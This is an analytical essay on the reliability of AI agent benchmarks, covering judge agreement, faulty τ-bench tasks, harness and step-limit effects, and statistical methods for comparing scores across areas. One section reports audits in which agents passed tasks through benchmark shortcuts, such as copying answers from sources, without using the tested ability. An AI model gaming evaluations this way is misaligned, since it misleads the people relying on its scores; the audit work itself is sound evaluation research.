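Im's two annotators agreed on policy compliance in 74.2% of runs. Both answered "compliant" most of the time, so they would have agreed on about 63% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore low, at (0.742 − 0.628) / (1 − 0.628) = 0.31. They agreed on whether the agent had handled the request in 84.2% of runs, with a kappa of 0.69.

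Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents (47%) reported no measure of this kind. This finding is about consistency and doesn't prove that the papers' scores are wrong. He chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the 47% isn't an estimate for the whole field. Five of the 55 also had no ratings to check. He also found that the measure was missing, unsuitable or incomplete in about 80% of the papers, but this is less certain because the four raters who classified them gave figures from 61% to 84%.

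### Credit for doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues reported the fault that affects 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks in an audit published in July 2025 with a checklist for benchmark builders. They ask whether an agent can succeed at a task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested, and whether a passing score means that it succeeded. They applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks and found that seven had faults on the first question and seven on the second. All ten had gaps in how they reported their results.

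In τ-bench, some customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final records match the original ones. An agent that returns empty responses also leaves the records unchanged, and the benchmark counted this as a success. Such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

An agent therefore gets the same credit for a well-founded refusal as for doing nothing. Suppose an agent passes the 19 airline tasks that need no change because it rarely manages to change anything, and also completes 10 of the other 31. It scores 58%, although it fulfilled less than a third of the requests it could have.

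The fault also produces a false gap between areas. Only 6% of the shop tasks are of this kind, so an agent that does nothing scores 38% for airlines and 6% for shops, and appears 32 points better at airline work.

Other faults made scores too low. In OSWorld, 13 of 46 browser tasks stopped working because the websites changed, which lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points. KernelBench, a programming benchmark, overestimated how often agents wrote correct code by about 31 points because its tests were too narrow, while the overestimate on WebArena was at most 5.2%. Because these errors differ in direction and size, readers can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

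Several groups have since repaired τ-bench. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the code repository for the audit, announces a patch that stops an agent from scoring 38% by doing nothing. For τ²-bench, Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* describes fixes for simulated customers that ended conversations too early or left out requirements. The project page *tau2 bench* later listed more than 75 corrections to airline, retail and banking tasks, which fixed errors such as wrong expected actions and impossible requirements.

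Princeton went further and kept only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. It dropped tasks with wrong answers, answers that contradicted the policy, unclear requests, or past dates that made the request impossible. Among the nine agents that handled altered inputs best on each version, the median success rate is 67.7% in *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and 47.2% in *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)*. Faulty tasks may not explain the whole 20-point gap, because the two groups of nine may contain different agents and the dropped tasks may have been harder. But the gap makes a score on the original airline tasks hard to compare with a score from any other area.

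### Whether success required the ability

An agent can also pass a task that looks sound without using the ability the task is meant to test. In their July 2026 audit, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. They count a run as misleading only if the benchmark left a shortcut open, the run benefited from it, and the scorer gave credit for the result. They don't count a run in which the agent comes across a hidden answer but doesn't use it.

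The audit found misleading credit in 67.0% of the runs from Frontier Science, a set of research problems, and in 66.7% of those from AutoLab. No other benchmark had a rate above 21.7%. The rate was 1.0% for a web search benchmark and zero for five sets of runs. Frontier Science alone accounts for 331 of the 431 runs with misleading credit.

These rates need careful reading because the samples were chosen differently. For Frontier Science, the audit looked only at the 494 of 960 attempts that passed, and the misleading runs it found make up 34% of all 960. For five other benchmarks, the auditors looked at runs they had already picked out as suspicious, so the rates don't describe those benchmarks as a whole.

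Shao and colleagues measure how much a shortcut adds to a score by subtracting the score without it from the score with it. In five cases, the difference ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most extreme case, the scorer gave full marks to an empty submission. These were cases where a comparison happened to exist, and one was a test the auditors built themselves, so they show how large the effect can be but not its usual size.

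The effect on a whole benchmark is smaller, because it also depends on how many runs benefit:

inflation of the overall score = share of runs that benefit × average gain in those runs

Shortcuts add at most one percentage point to the search benchmark score (1.0% of attempts × a gain of 1.00). For Frontier Science, they would add about 15 points (34% of attempts × a gain of 0.447), though this figure is rough because the gain comes from a hand-labelled subset. Shortcuts alone could therefore make an agent's research and search scores differ by over ten points.

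The audit used a model judge, GPT-5.5, which had to cite evidence from the record for each finding. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, it found 29 of the 38 cases of copying from a source and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 agents that had worked out the answer themselves. Because it missed 9 cases and wrongly flagged only 2, the true rate for Frontier Science may be higher than the audit's figure.

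### Making a model judge usable

Despite Im's results, many tasks leave no alternative to a model judge. No gold answer exists for "Which of these two flats would suit us better?", and the final records can't show whether the agent explained the lease correctly. Fixed rules can also be worse than a judge. Caban cites a study by Gurram in which a rule that searched for expected words agreed with human markers barely more than chance, with a kappa of 0.05. A judge built on the small model GPT-4o-mini reached 0.57, and two people reached 0.84 with each other.

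A judge needs a clear definition of success. VitaBench's judge was reliable only when it had a rubric. A rubric for the airline task could include whether the ticket met the conditions for cancellation, which is easier to check than whether the whole run complied with a long policy. A program should check any available records, and the judge should grade only what those records can't show.

Replacing the judge with other models tests whether the scoring is consistent. *OmniaBench* had five models mark the same 1,102 runs, and they were unanimous on 86.3% of rubric items. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.573, below the 0.67 that Caban recommends even for exploratory work. With about nine items per run, some 73% of runs would contain at least one disputed item (1 − 0.863^8.9) if the disputes were spread evenly. Under an all-or-nothing rule, many of these disputes don't matter because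 the agent has failed another item, but a single dispute decides the result of an otherwise perfect run.

Caban also recommends judges from at least two companies, since models tend to give higher scores to work by models from their own family. In OmniaBench's main results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, the simulated user and one of the agents tested. Even when all the judges agree, they can be making the same mistake, as the paper acknowledges, and only comparing their verdicts with human ones can reveal it.

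That comparison should count errors in both directions. If t is the true success rate, a the share of correct runs that the judge passes, and b the share of incorrect runs that it passes, then:

observed score = t × a + (1 − t) × b

A tester who has estimated a and b from human labels can solve this for the true rate:

t = (observed score − b) / (a − b)

The correction works if a and b are far apart. For a judge that passes 95% of correct runs and 10% of incorrect ones, a one-point error in the observed score changes the estimate by 1.2 points. For Im's judge, which passes about 97% and 92%, the same error changes the estimate by more than 20 points, so no correction can make the score usable.

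A judge may also be more lenient in one area than in another. Suppose an agent truly succeeds at 60% of tasks in both finance and personal life, and the judge passes 95% of the correct runs in each. Suppose the judge also passes 10% of the incorrect finance runs but 40% of the incorrect personal-life runs, because a friendly but unsuitable restaurant suggestion is harder to fault than a wrong figure. The agent then scores 61% in finance and 73% in personal life. A tester with human labels only for finance would miss the difference in leniency, so the tester needs a labelled sample from each area.

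## Comparing scores across areas, premise by premise

In ToolEyes, GPT-4 scored 73.99% in real-time search and 61.58% in financial transactions. It seems to follow that GPT-4 was better at searching than at finance, but that conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Both areas use the same scoring rule.
2. The tasks represent what people ask for in each area.
3. The tasks in the two areas are equally difficult.
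4. The agent worked under the same conditions in both.
5. The gap is larger than chance would produce.

Scoring rules often differ across areas, because benchmarks tend to grade searches by the answer and bookings by the records. Representative tasks are rare, because benchmark builders drop requests that are hard to reproduce or grade. Published scores can be used to test the premises about difficulty, conditions and chance.

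### Difficulty: how other models did on the same tasks

If finance tasks are simply harder, other models should also do worse on them. Ye and colleagues published area scores for all ten models in ToolEyes. The table compares each score with the same model's plain average over the seven areas, which was 70.2% for GPT-4:

| Area | GPT-4's score | GPT-4, compared with its own average | Ten models, compared with their own averages |
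|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 80.24% | +10.0 | +6.4 |
| Data understanding | 71.58% | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| Real-time search | 73.99% | +3.8 | −0.3 |
| Application manipulation | 70.33% | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Personal life | 68.06% | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| Information retrieval | 65.68% | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| Financial transactions | 61.58% | −8.6 | −5.3 |

GPT-4 scored 8.6 points below its own average on finance, but the ten models scored on average 5.3 points below theirs. About three fifths of GPT-4's shortfall is therefore typical of the group. The gap between real-time search and finance was 12.4 points for GPT-4 and 5.0 for the average model, which leaves 7.4 points that might be particular to GPT-4.

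The same comparison works for the whole table. Each of the 70 scores is the sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + area effect + remainder

For GPT-4 in finance, the sum is:

61.58 = 36.68 + 33.53 − 5.25 − 3.38

The model effect is how far GPT-4's average lies above the mean of all 70 scores, and the area effect is how far the finance average lies below that mean. Only the part of GPT-4's finance score that the mean and these two effects don't account for can reflect a weakness in finance specific to GPT-4, and that part also includes chance variation.

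Across the table, differences between models account for 94% of the variation, differences between areas for 3%, and the remainder for 3.5%. The models' share is so large partly because their overall scores range from 5% to 70%. For the three strongest models alone (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v2), the shares are 51%, 37% and 12%. Three models are a small sample, but people usually choose between agents of similar strength, and among such agents differences between areas account for much more than 3% of the variation.

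Ye and colleagues concluded that models have preferences for particular areas. For each model, they compared scores across the seven areas using Welch's analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance. The differences were statistically significant for nine of the ten models, all except Vicuna-1.5-13B.

These tests can't distinguish a preference from a difference in difficulty. If finance tasks lowered every model's score by exactly ten points and no model had any preference, the tests would still give a significant result for every model, given enough requests, because each model's finance average would be lower. To find a preference, one has to compare models and check whether the pattern of high and low areas differs between them.

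Ye and colleagues' explanation for the pattern also fits difficulty better than preference. In text generation and data understanding, an agent can often pass on a tool's output as its answer. In information retrieval and finance, the agent has to sort through a lot of irrelevant material in the output, which would make these areas harder for any model.

### Chance: how many tasks are behind a gap

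OmniaBench divides its tasks into business, consumer and general office tasks. The published percentages for its challenging subset fit 323, 215 and 106 tasks. For example, Claude-Sonnet-5's score of 60.68% on business tasks is 196 out of 323. It scored 48.11% on office tasks, or 51 out of 106, so the gap is 12.6 points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of tasks, the standard error of the gap is:

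√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = 5.6 points

The gap is 2.3 times its standard error. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one of every 40 comparisons, so taken alone it looks like a real difference. GLM-5.2 scored almost the same on business tasks (57.28%) and office tasks (57.55%).

However, Claude-Sonnet-5's gap is the largest among 22 models. If no model had a real gap and the models were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one of the 22 would show a gap this large.

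Difficulty doesn't explain this gap, because the 22 models averaged only 0.6 points higher on business tasks than on office tasks. But the gap varies between models about as much as it would by chance. Its standard deviation is 5.4 points, and chance alone would produce about 5.3 if each model had attempted a separate random draw of tasks. Because the models all attempted the same tasks, chance should have somewhat less effect, so small real differences between them remain possible.

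The gap needed to rule out chance falls slowly as the number of tasks grows. The table shows it for an agent that solves about half the tasks in both areas, at 95% confidence:

| Tasks in each area | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 7 | 52 points |
| 50 | 20 points |
| 100 | 14 points |
| 200 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points |

The figure in the first row is only rough, but it matters for OmniaBench, whose challenging subset has about seven tasks for each of its 90 broad areas. *OmniaBench* compares four models in ten of these areas. GLM-5.2 did best in shopping and healthcare, Claude-Opus-4.7 in productivity, lifestyle and navigation, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in travel, banking and business. *OmniaBench* cites these changes in rank as evidence that the models have different strengths. With so few tasks per area, four equally good models would also come first in different areas by chance.

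Results also vary between runs on the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. An agent's pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked. In OmniaBench's repeated runs, the overall score had a standard deviation of 1.07 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 2.68 for Qwen3.6-27B. Scores for single areas should vary more, since they average over fewer tasks.

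Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers of most of them can't tell whether a gap between scores could be due to chance. Their review ends in 2024, but *FlyAOC* (2026) lists several influential agent benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld, that report scores without formal confidence intervals.

Even a correct standard error covers only part of the uncertainty. The formula treats the tasks as a random sample from their area, but Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the papers used any random sampling. If a builder picks finance tasks from one convenient source, adding more tasks from that source makes the score more precise but no more representative of finance.

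### Conditions: the harness

Scores for different areas often come from different benchmarks, each with its own harness. Li and colleagues measured the harness's effect on scores in AGENCYBENCH by running the same models on ten of its scenarios with their own harness, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

| Model | Benchmark's own harness | Anthropic's harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
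| GPT-5.2 | 57.4% | 53.5% | 58.7% |
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 50.8% | 71.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 46.3% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 50.5% | 44.6% | 37.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% |

GPT-5.2 beats Claude-4.5-Opus by 6.6 points in the benchmark's harness and by 11.6 in OpenAI's, but loses to it by 17.8 in Anthropic's. If one benchmark tested search with Anthropic's harness and another tested finance with OpenAI's, Claude-4.5-Opus could appear 24 points better at search than at finance, GPT-5.2 about 5 points worse and Gemini-3-Pro about equal, even if each model were equally good at both.

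Ten scenarios is a small sample, but larger tests show similar effects. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

Testing more tasks doesn't remove this problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nearly 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 harnesses. They estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. In simplified notation, with t tasks and h harnesses, their formula is:

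reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T measures how much the models' relative standing depends on the task, H measures how much it depends on the harness, and E measures the remaining noise. As t grows, T/t and E/(t × h) shrink towards zero, but H/h stays the same. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, the estimated reliability was 0.148, and an infinite number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153.

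Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models, but from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of a model and a harness. A ranking of complete agents is therefore much more reliable for a user choosing a finished product than for a developer comparing models.

A harness that lowers every model's score by ten points doesn't change the models' ranking if they all use it. Hardy and colleagues point out that such effects cancel only when the things being compared share the same conditions. If finance tasks use that harness and search tasks don't, all models will appear ten points worse at finance.

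A harness can also do the model's work. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) re-examined ComtradeBench in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. In this benchmark, an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable simulated service and cleans them. The original harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

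Zhang and colleagues then left those decisions to the model and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude-Fable-5 scored 0.974 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0. It took both changes to separate the models properly. The new test also required models to copy out all the records, so a zero may partly reflect trouble with copying. Still, readers could learn almost nothing about the models from the original 97.5, and comparing it with their scores in another area would have been meaningless.

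### Conditions: step limits and task formats

Setting the same step limit in every area doesn't guarantee equal conditions, because some tasks need more steps than others. *SceneActBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in 3D scenes, calculated what agents would have scored if their runs had been stopped at various limits between 10 and 150 steps. Raising the limit from 10 to 150 increased overall scores by 12.0 to 27.7 points and changed the ranking of the agents. Camera tasks gained 51.3 points on average, while the changes on tasks with articulated objects ranged from −3.0 to +6.1. A tester could therefore create or remove a large gap between these two kinds of task just by choosing the limit.

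A limit on tool calls or rounds stops affecting scores once nearly all tasks fit within it. On *EpiBench* (2026), which tests research over several rounds, agents improved when the limit rose from 5 to 10 tool calls but hardly at all from 10 to 15. In ToolEyes, where the limit was nine rounds, GPT-4 needed 2.8 rounds on average and LLaMA-2-chat-7B needed 7.0, so the limit probably lowered the weaker model's score more.

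Benchmarks differ even in the units they use to limit how much a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found limits on clock time, on the number of turns and on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The token limits ranged from 16,000 for a health benchmark to a million for a mathematics one.

The format of a task can matter more than its area. OmniaBench reports its results both ways:

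| Tasks | Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 43.03% | 57.28% |
| Consumer | 40.93% | 55.81% |
| Office | 45.28% | 57.55% |
| Conversation with a simulated user | 54.80% | 54.80% |
| Single request | 27.50% | 69.00% |
| Scheduling and optimisation | 25.00% | 26.67% |
| Complicated procedure | 36.67% | 60.00% |

Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro's scores differ by about 4 points across the three areas but by 30 across the four formats. It ties with GLM-5.2 when the user reveals their wishes over a conversation, but scores over 40 points lower when the user states them all in one request.

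A single-request task also has about three times as much text as a conversation task, three times as many records to search and 13 rubric items instead of 9, so Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro may have trouble with long instructions or large databases rather than with the single-request format itself.

Whatever the cause, an uneven mix of formats can produce a false gap between areas. Suppose that 80% of search tasks are conversations and 20% are single requests, while finance tasks have the opposite mix. If the subject makes no difference at all, the two models would score:

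| Model | Search | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 49% | 33% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58% | 66% |

The first model would appear 16 points better at search, and the second about 8 points better at finance. Benchmark builders can prevent this by using the same mix of formats in every area, or by reporting area scores separately for each format.

### Points and odds

Suppose agent A scores 90% in search and 80% in finance, and agent B scores 60% in search and 40% in finance. B's score drops 20 points from search to finance and A's drops 10, so B seems to have the greater weakness in finance.

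Odds give a different picture. The odds of success are the number of successes for each failure:

| Agent | Odds in search | Odds in finance | Search odds divided by finance odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90/10 = 9 | 80/20 = 4 | 2.25 |
| B | 60/40 = 1.5 | 40/60 = 0.67 | 2.25 |

Both agents' odds of success fall by the same factor, so finance is equally hard for both on this scale. But A's failure rate doubles, from 10% to 20%, while B's rises by half, from 40% to 60%, so A has the greater weakness by that measure.

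The same thing happens with real scores. LLaMA-2-chat-7B fell from 13.56% in real-time search to 8.33% in finance, a loss of 5.2 points, while GPT-4 lost 12.4 points. Their odds fell by nearly the same factor, 1.73 for LLaMA-2-chat-7B and 1.77 for GPT-4. ToolEyes scores are average marks, not success rates, so odds are only another way of expressing them here. But LLaMA-2-chat-7B couldn't have lost more than 13.56 points, so its loss in points is a poor standard for judging GPT-4's.

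Psychologists face the same problem with memory tests. *Discourse on measurement* shows how two groups can lose the same amount of memory strength while the percentage of words they recall falls by different amounts. The percentage has no fixed relationship to memory strength, so comparing the drops in percentage points can't show whose memory faded faster.

Percentage points are the right scale for finding how many more tasks an agent will fail in one area than in another, since a 20-point gap means 20 more failures per 100 tasks. No scale is obviously right for judging whether an agent is especially weak in one area, and the answer may depend on which scale is used.

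If agent A beats agent B in search and B beats A in finance, no rescaling that keeps higher scores higher can remove the reversal. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains the general rule that some rescaling can always remove a difference in patterns when the lines on a graph don't cross, but not when they do.

On OmniaBench, two models swap order between task formats. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 65.00% on scheduling and optimisation tasks, against 26.67% for GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.2 led by 69.00% to 59.00% on single requests. The first difference is more than four times its standard error and the second about twice. The evidence for the second is weaker than that ratio suggests, because this pair was picked from a table of 22 models for standing out.

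Reversals between areas are harder to establish. Claude-Sonnet-5 scored 12.4 points higher than Qwen3.7-Max on business tasks and 7.5 points lower on office tasks. The office-task gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 7 points, so it may well be due to chance.

### Three ways to correct for difficulty

A benchmark can give people the same tasks and compare the agent with them in each area. Only 32.4% of the papers in the review by Bean and colleagues included a human baseline. The correction assumes that the people are equally good at both areas. Suppose an agent scores 60% in search and 40% in finance:

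| Comparison group | Group's score in search | Group's score in finance | Agent's lead in search | Agent's lead in finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 50% | 20% | +10 | +20 |
| Accountants | 50% | 80% | +10 | −40 |

The agent is stronger in finance than ordinary adults but much weaker than accountants. A human baseline is therefore useful only if readers are told who the people were and care about that comparison.

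Another correction is to compare the agent with a fixed set of models, as the ToolEyes table does. This assumes the reference models share no strengths or weaknesses. If every developer trains heavily on search, search tasks will look easy, and an agent that searches as well as the others won't appear strong at it.

The choice of reference models can even reverse which area a model is relatively stronger in. In the full AGENCYBENCH results, Claude-4.5-Opus scored 68.8% in research and 64.4% in using tools through the Model Context Protocol. Li and colleagues report each commercial model's distance from GPT-5.2, which for Claude-4.5-Opus is +4.4 in research and +12.3 in tools, making it relatively stronger in tools. Compared with the average of all nine models, it leads by 21.0 points in research and 13.3 in tools, making it relatively stronger in research. The results differ because GPT-5.2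 was itself much better at research than the average model.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* also warns that a task's average failure rate is not the same as its difficulty. If only weak models attempt an easy task, its failure rate will still be high. A third correction accounts for this by estimating the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together.

The simplest version gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and relates them through a logistic curve:

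chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The logarithm of an agent's odds of success on a task is θ − b, its ability minus the task's difficulty. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and a given increase in difficulty divides every agent's odds by the same factor. The model therefore formalizes the comparison in odds.

With the search difficulty set to 0, the model gives agent A an ability of 2.20 and agent B an ability of 0.41. A finance difficulty of 0.81 then reproduces all four scores, so there is no need to assume that either agent is especially weak in finance.

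Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a similar formula to put many benchmarks on one scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Models don't all have to attempt every benchmark, as long as the benchmarks they attempt overlap enough to connect them.

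Specialisation appears as a difference between a model's predicted and actual scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted, while several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

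The formula assumes that one number describes a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not true. They chose this assumption for simplicity and found that the formula predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with many results. The formula tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks, on which few models have scored well so far.

A common scale also doesn't remove the effects of harness or scoring. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes that a task's fitted difficulty can include how strictly it is scored and how familiar it is, and an agent's fitted ability can include how good its harness is. If finance tasks are scored more strictly than search tasks, their fitted difficulty will be higher.

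The scale has no natural zero or unit either. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so Ho and colleagues had to fix one benchmark's difficulty at 0. *BRIDGE* (2026) ties the scale to the time people need for each task. Comparing areas this way would require assuming that a search task and a financial analysis task that each take a person an hour are equally difficult for an agent.

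Because the scale has no fixed zero, no such model can show whether a single agent is better at search than at finance. Suppose we give each agent separate abilities for search and finance. Its chance of success at a search task then depends only on its search ability minus the task's difficulty. If we add one unit to every agent's search ability and one to every search task's difficulty, all the predictions stay the same. The data therefore can't show whether all the agents are especially good at search or the search tasks are easy. Adding more agents and tasks doesn't help, because the same shift works for any number of them.

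### The safest comparisons

The safest comparison is between two agents on the same tasks in one area, with the same harness, limits and scorer. Both agents then face the same difficulty, and chance affects the gap between their scores less, because only the tasks on which they differ contribute to it. Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 100 tasks, of which A alone solves 12 and B alone solves 4. A leads by 8 points, and the standard error of that gap is about 4 points. If they had attempted different sets of 100 tasks, it would be about 7 points.

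This comparison still depends on the harness, which may suit one model better. Testers who want to compare the models themselves should repeat the comparison with several harnesses. A company choosing between two complete products should test each with its own harness.

The next safest comparison is of two agents' results across two areas. "A beats B in search, and B beats A in finance" doesn't assume that the areas are equally difficult, and it holds on any scale. If A leads in both areas, the sizes of its leads can still be compared, but the result is more trustworthy if the same area shows the larger lead in both points and odds. In ToolEyes, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5-turbo by 13.1 points in real-time search and 8.7 points in finance, and its odds were 1.83 times as high in search and 1.43 times as high in finance. GPT-4 seems relatively stronger in search by both measures, but with 56 search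 requests and 50 finance requests, the difference between the leads may be due to chance.

Comparing a single agent's scores in two areas is the riskiest comparison, and the one readers are most likely to make. It is still useful for deciding which work to give the agent, provided the tasks resemble that work. If an agent scores 74% on a company's own search requests and 62% on its own finance requests, the company should check the finance answers more carefully, whether the agent is worse at finance or the finance requests are harder.

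## Whether the areas measure different abilities

If agents rank in nearly the same order on search and finance, a leaderboard's finance column adds little to its search column. A separate column for an area is useful only if some agents do better or worse in that area than their other scores would predict.

### One quantity behind many scores

Factor analysis looks for this in the correlations between scores. The invented table below shows them for four areas across a large group of agents:

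| | Search | Personal life | Applications | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Personal life | 0.72 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Applications | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Finance | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1 |

A single hidden quantity, called a factor, can reproduce the whole table. Each area has a loading, which here is its correlation with the factor. If the areas share nothing else, then:

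correlation between two areas = loading of one × loading of the other

Loadings of 0.9 for search, 0.8 for personal life, 0.9 for applications and 0.7 for finance give all six correlations. The correlation between search and finance, for example, is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. Squaring a loading gives the share of an area's variation that the factor explains, which is 81% for search but 49% for finance. The other 51% could be skill specific to finance or chance, and this table can't show which.

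If applications and finance correlated at 0.85 instead of 0.63, reproducing the table would require a second factor. That factor might reflect how carefully an agent changes records, but this interpretation would be the researcher's guess, since the calculation produces only numbers.

Scores that rise together, as with intent comprehension and planning in ToolEyes, may share a cause without measuring one underlying ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, for example, vocabulary and running speed rise together because both increase with age. Language models' scores could rise together with release date, since newer models tend to have more computing power, better data and better training.

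Epoch AI, a research group, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. But the group warns that such correlations are higher when the models' release dates are spread widely. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one.

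Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one ability underlies every task, so a developer who improves it improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. In an area that developers have neglected, a generally strong agent should do well in the deep world but may do badly in the contingent one.

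The analysis found weak evidence for the contingent world. Besides the main dimension, it found a small second one, barely distinguishable from noise, that favoured agent tasks over vision and hard maths. Several Claude models were at one end of it, and GPT-5 and versions of GPT-4o were at the other, which fits Anthropic's focus on agents that write code.

### A structural test and a predictive test

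Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether benchmarks of practical work should have their own columns. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of July 6, 2026. One operator runs all the models on that leaderboard in one harness. The data cover 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The main tests used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

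Four of the benchmarks represent work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line), τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench. The other eight include science questions, physics problems, long documents and instruction following. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds beforehand, but the only evidence for this is the timestamps on Zhu's own files, which date the plan 59 minutes before the data.

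The structural test checks whether the work benchmarks form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Release date explained about half of the variation in this factor (R² = 0.505). After Zhu removed the release-date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. This 14.9-point drop just missed the plan's 15-point threshold, and its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the size of the date effect is very uncertain. The adjustment also removes real progress, because newer models are often better.

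Any set of scores produces some extra factors by chance, so Zhu kept a factor only if it was larger than random data of the same size would normally produce. On this scale, a factor of size 1 accounts for as much variation as one benchmark. The first factor measured 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, but the second measured 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only one factor passed after the date adjustment too, so the work benchmarks did not have a separate factor.

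In the exploratory version with three factors, all four work benchmarks did load mainly on the same factor. But that factor is not simply "practical work", because AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers, also loaded mainly on it. Its loading was 0.69, higher than those of τ³-Banking (0.54) and τ²-Bench (0.50).

The predictive test hides one work benchmark and predicts its scores from the other eleven. One prediction uses their plain average, and the other uses three factors calculated from them. Zhu fitted each method on four fifths of the configurations, tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated until every configuration had been in the test group. The average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. The table shows how much the squared error fell, on a scale where each benchmark's scores have a variance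 of 1:

| Hidden benchmark | Improvement with three factors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.044 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | 0.028 | 0.001 to 0.056 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.056 | 0.008 to 0.103 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.038 | −0.011 to 0.086 |
| All four together | 0.037 | 0.019 to 0.055 |

The extra factors reduce the error left by the average by 0.037 overall, or about a sixth. The improvement was largest for τ³-Banking, the benchmark closest to financial transactions, which suggests that success at the simulated bank depends on more than general strength. For τ²-Bench, the interval includes zero, so the extra factors may not have helped at all. But its estimated improvement is larger than GDPval's, so the result is uncertain and doesn't show that the average is enough.

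Both verdicts can be right because the tests check different things. A pupil's average mark predicts their physics mark quite well, and separate marks for maths and languages may predict it slightly better, even if physics has no factor of its own. With only 96 configurations, the structural test also requires a large effect, while the predictive test can detect a small one. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. The 12 benchmarks therefore seem to measure more than one thing, but those things don't divide into work and everything else.

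However, the predictive result depends on the method. It comes from ridge regression, which adds up weighted scores. With two methods based on decision trees, which split the models into groups step by step, the three factors made predictions worse by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu gives more weight to ridge regression because its errors were smaller and 96 cases are few for tree methods. This is reasonable, but the plan didn't specify a method, and the interval of 0.019 to 0.055 leaves out the uncertainty from choosing one. The predictions for each work benchmark also drew on the other three. Zhu didn't run the harder test of hiding all four at once.

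### Other batteries, other factors

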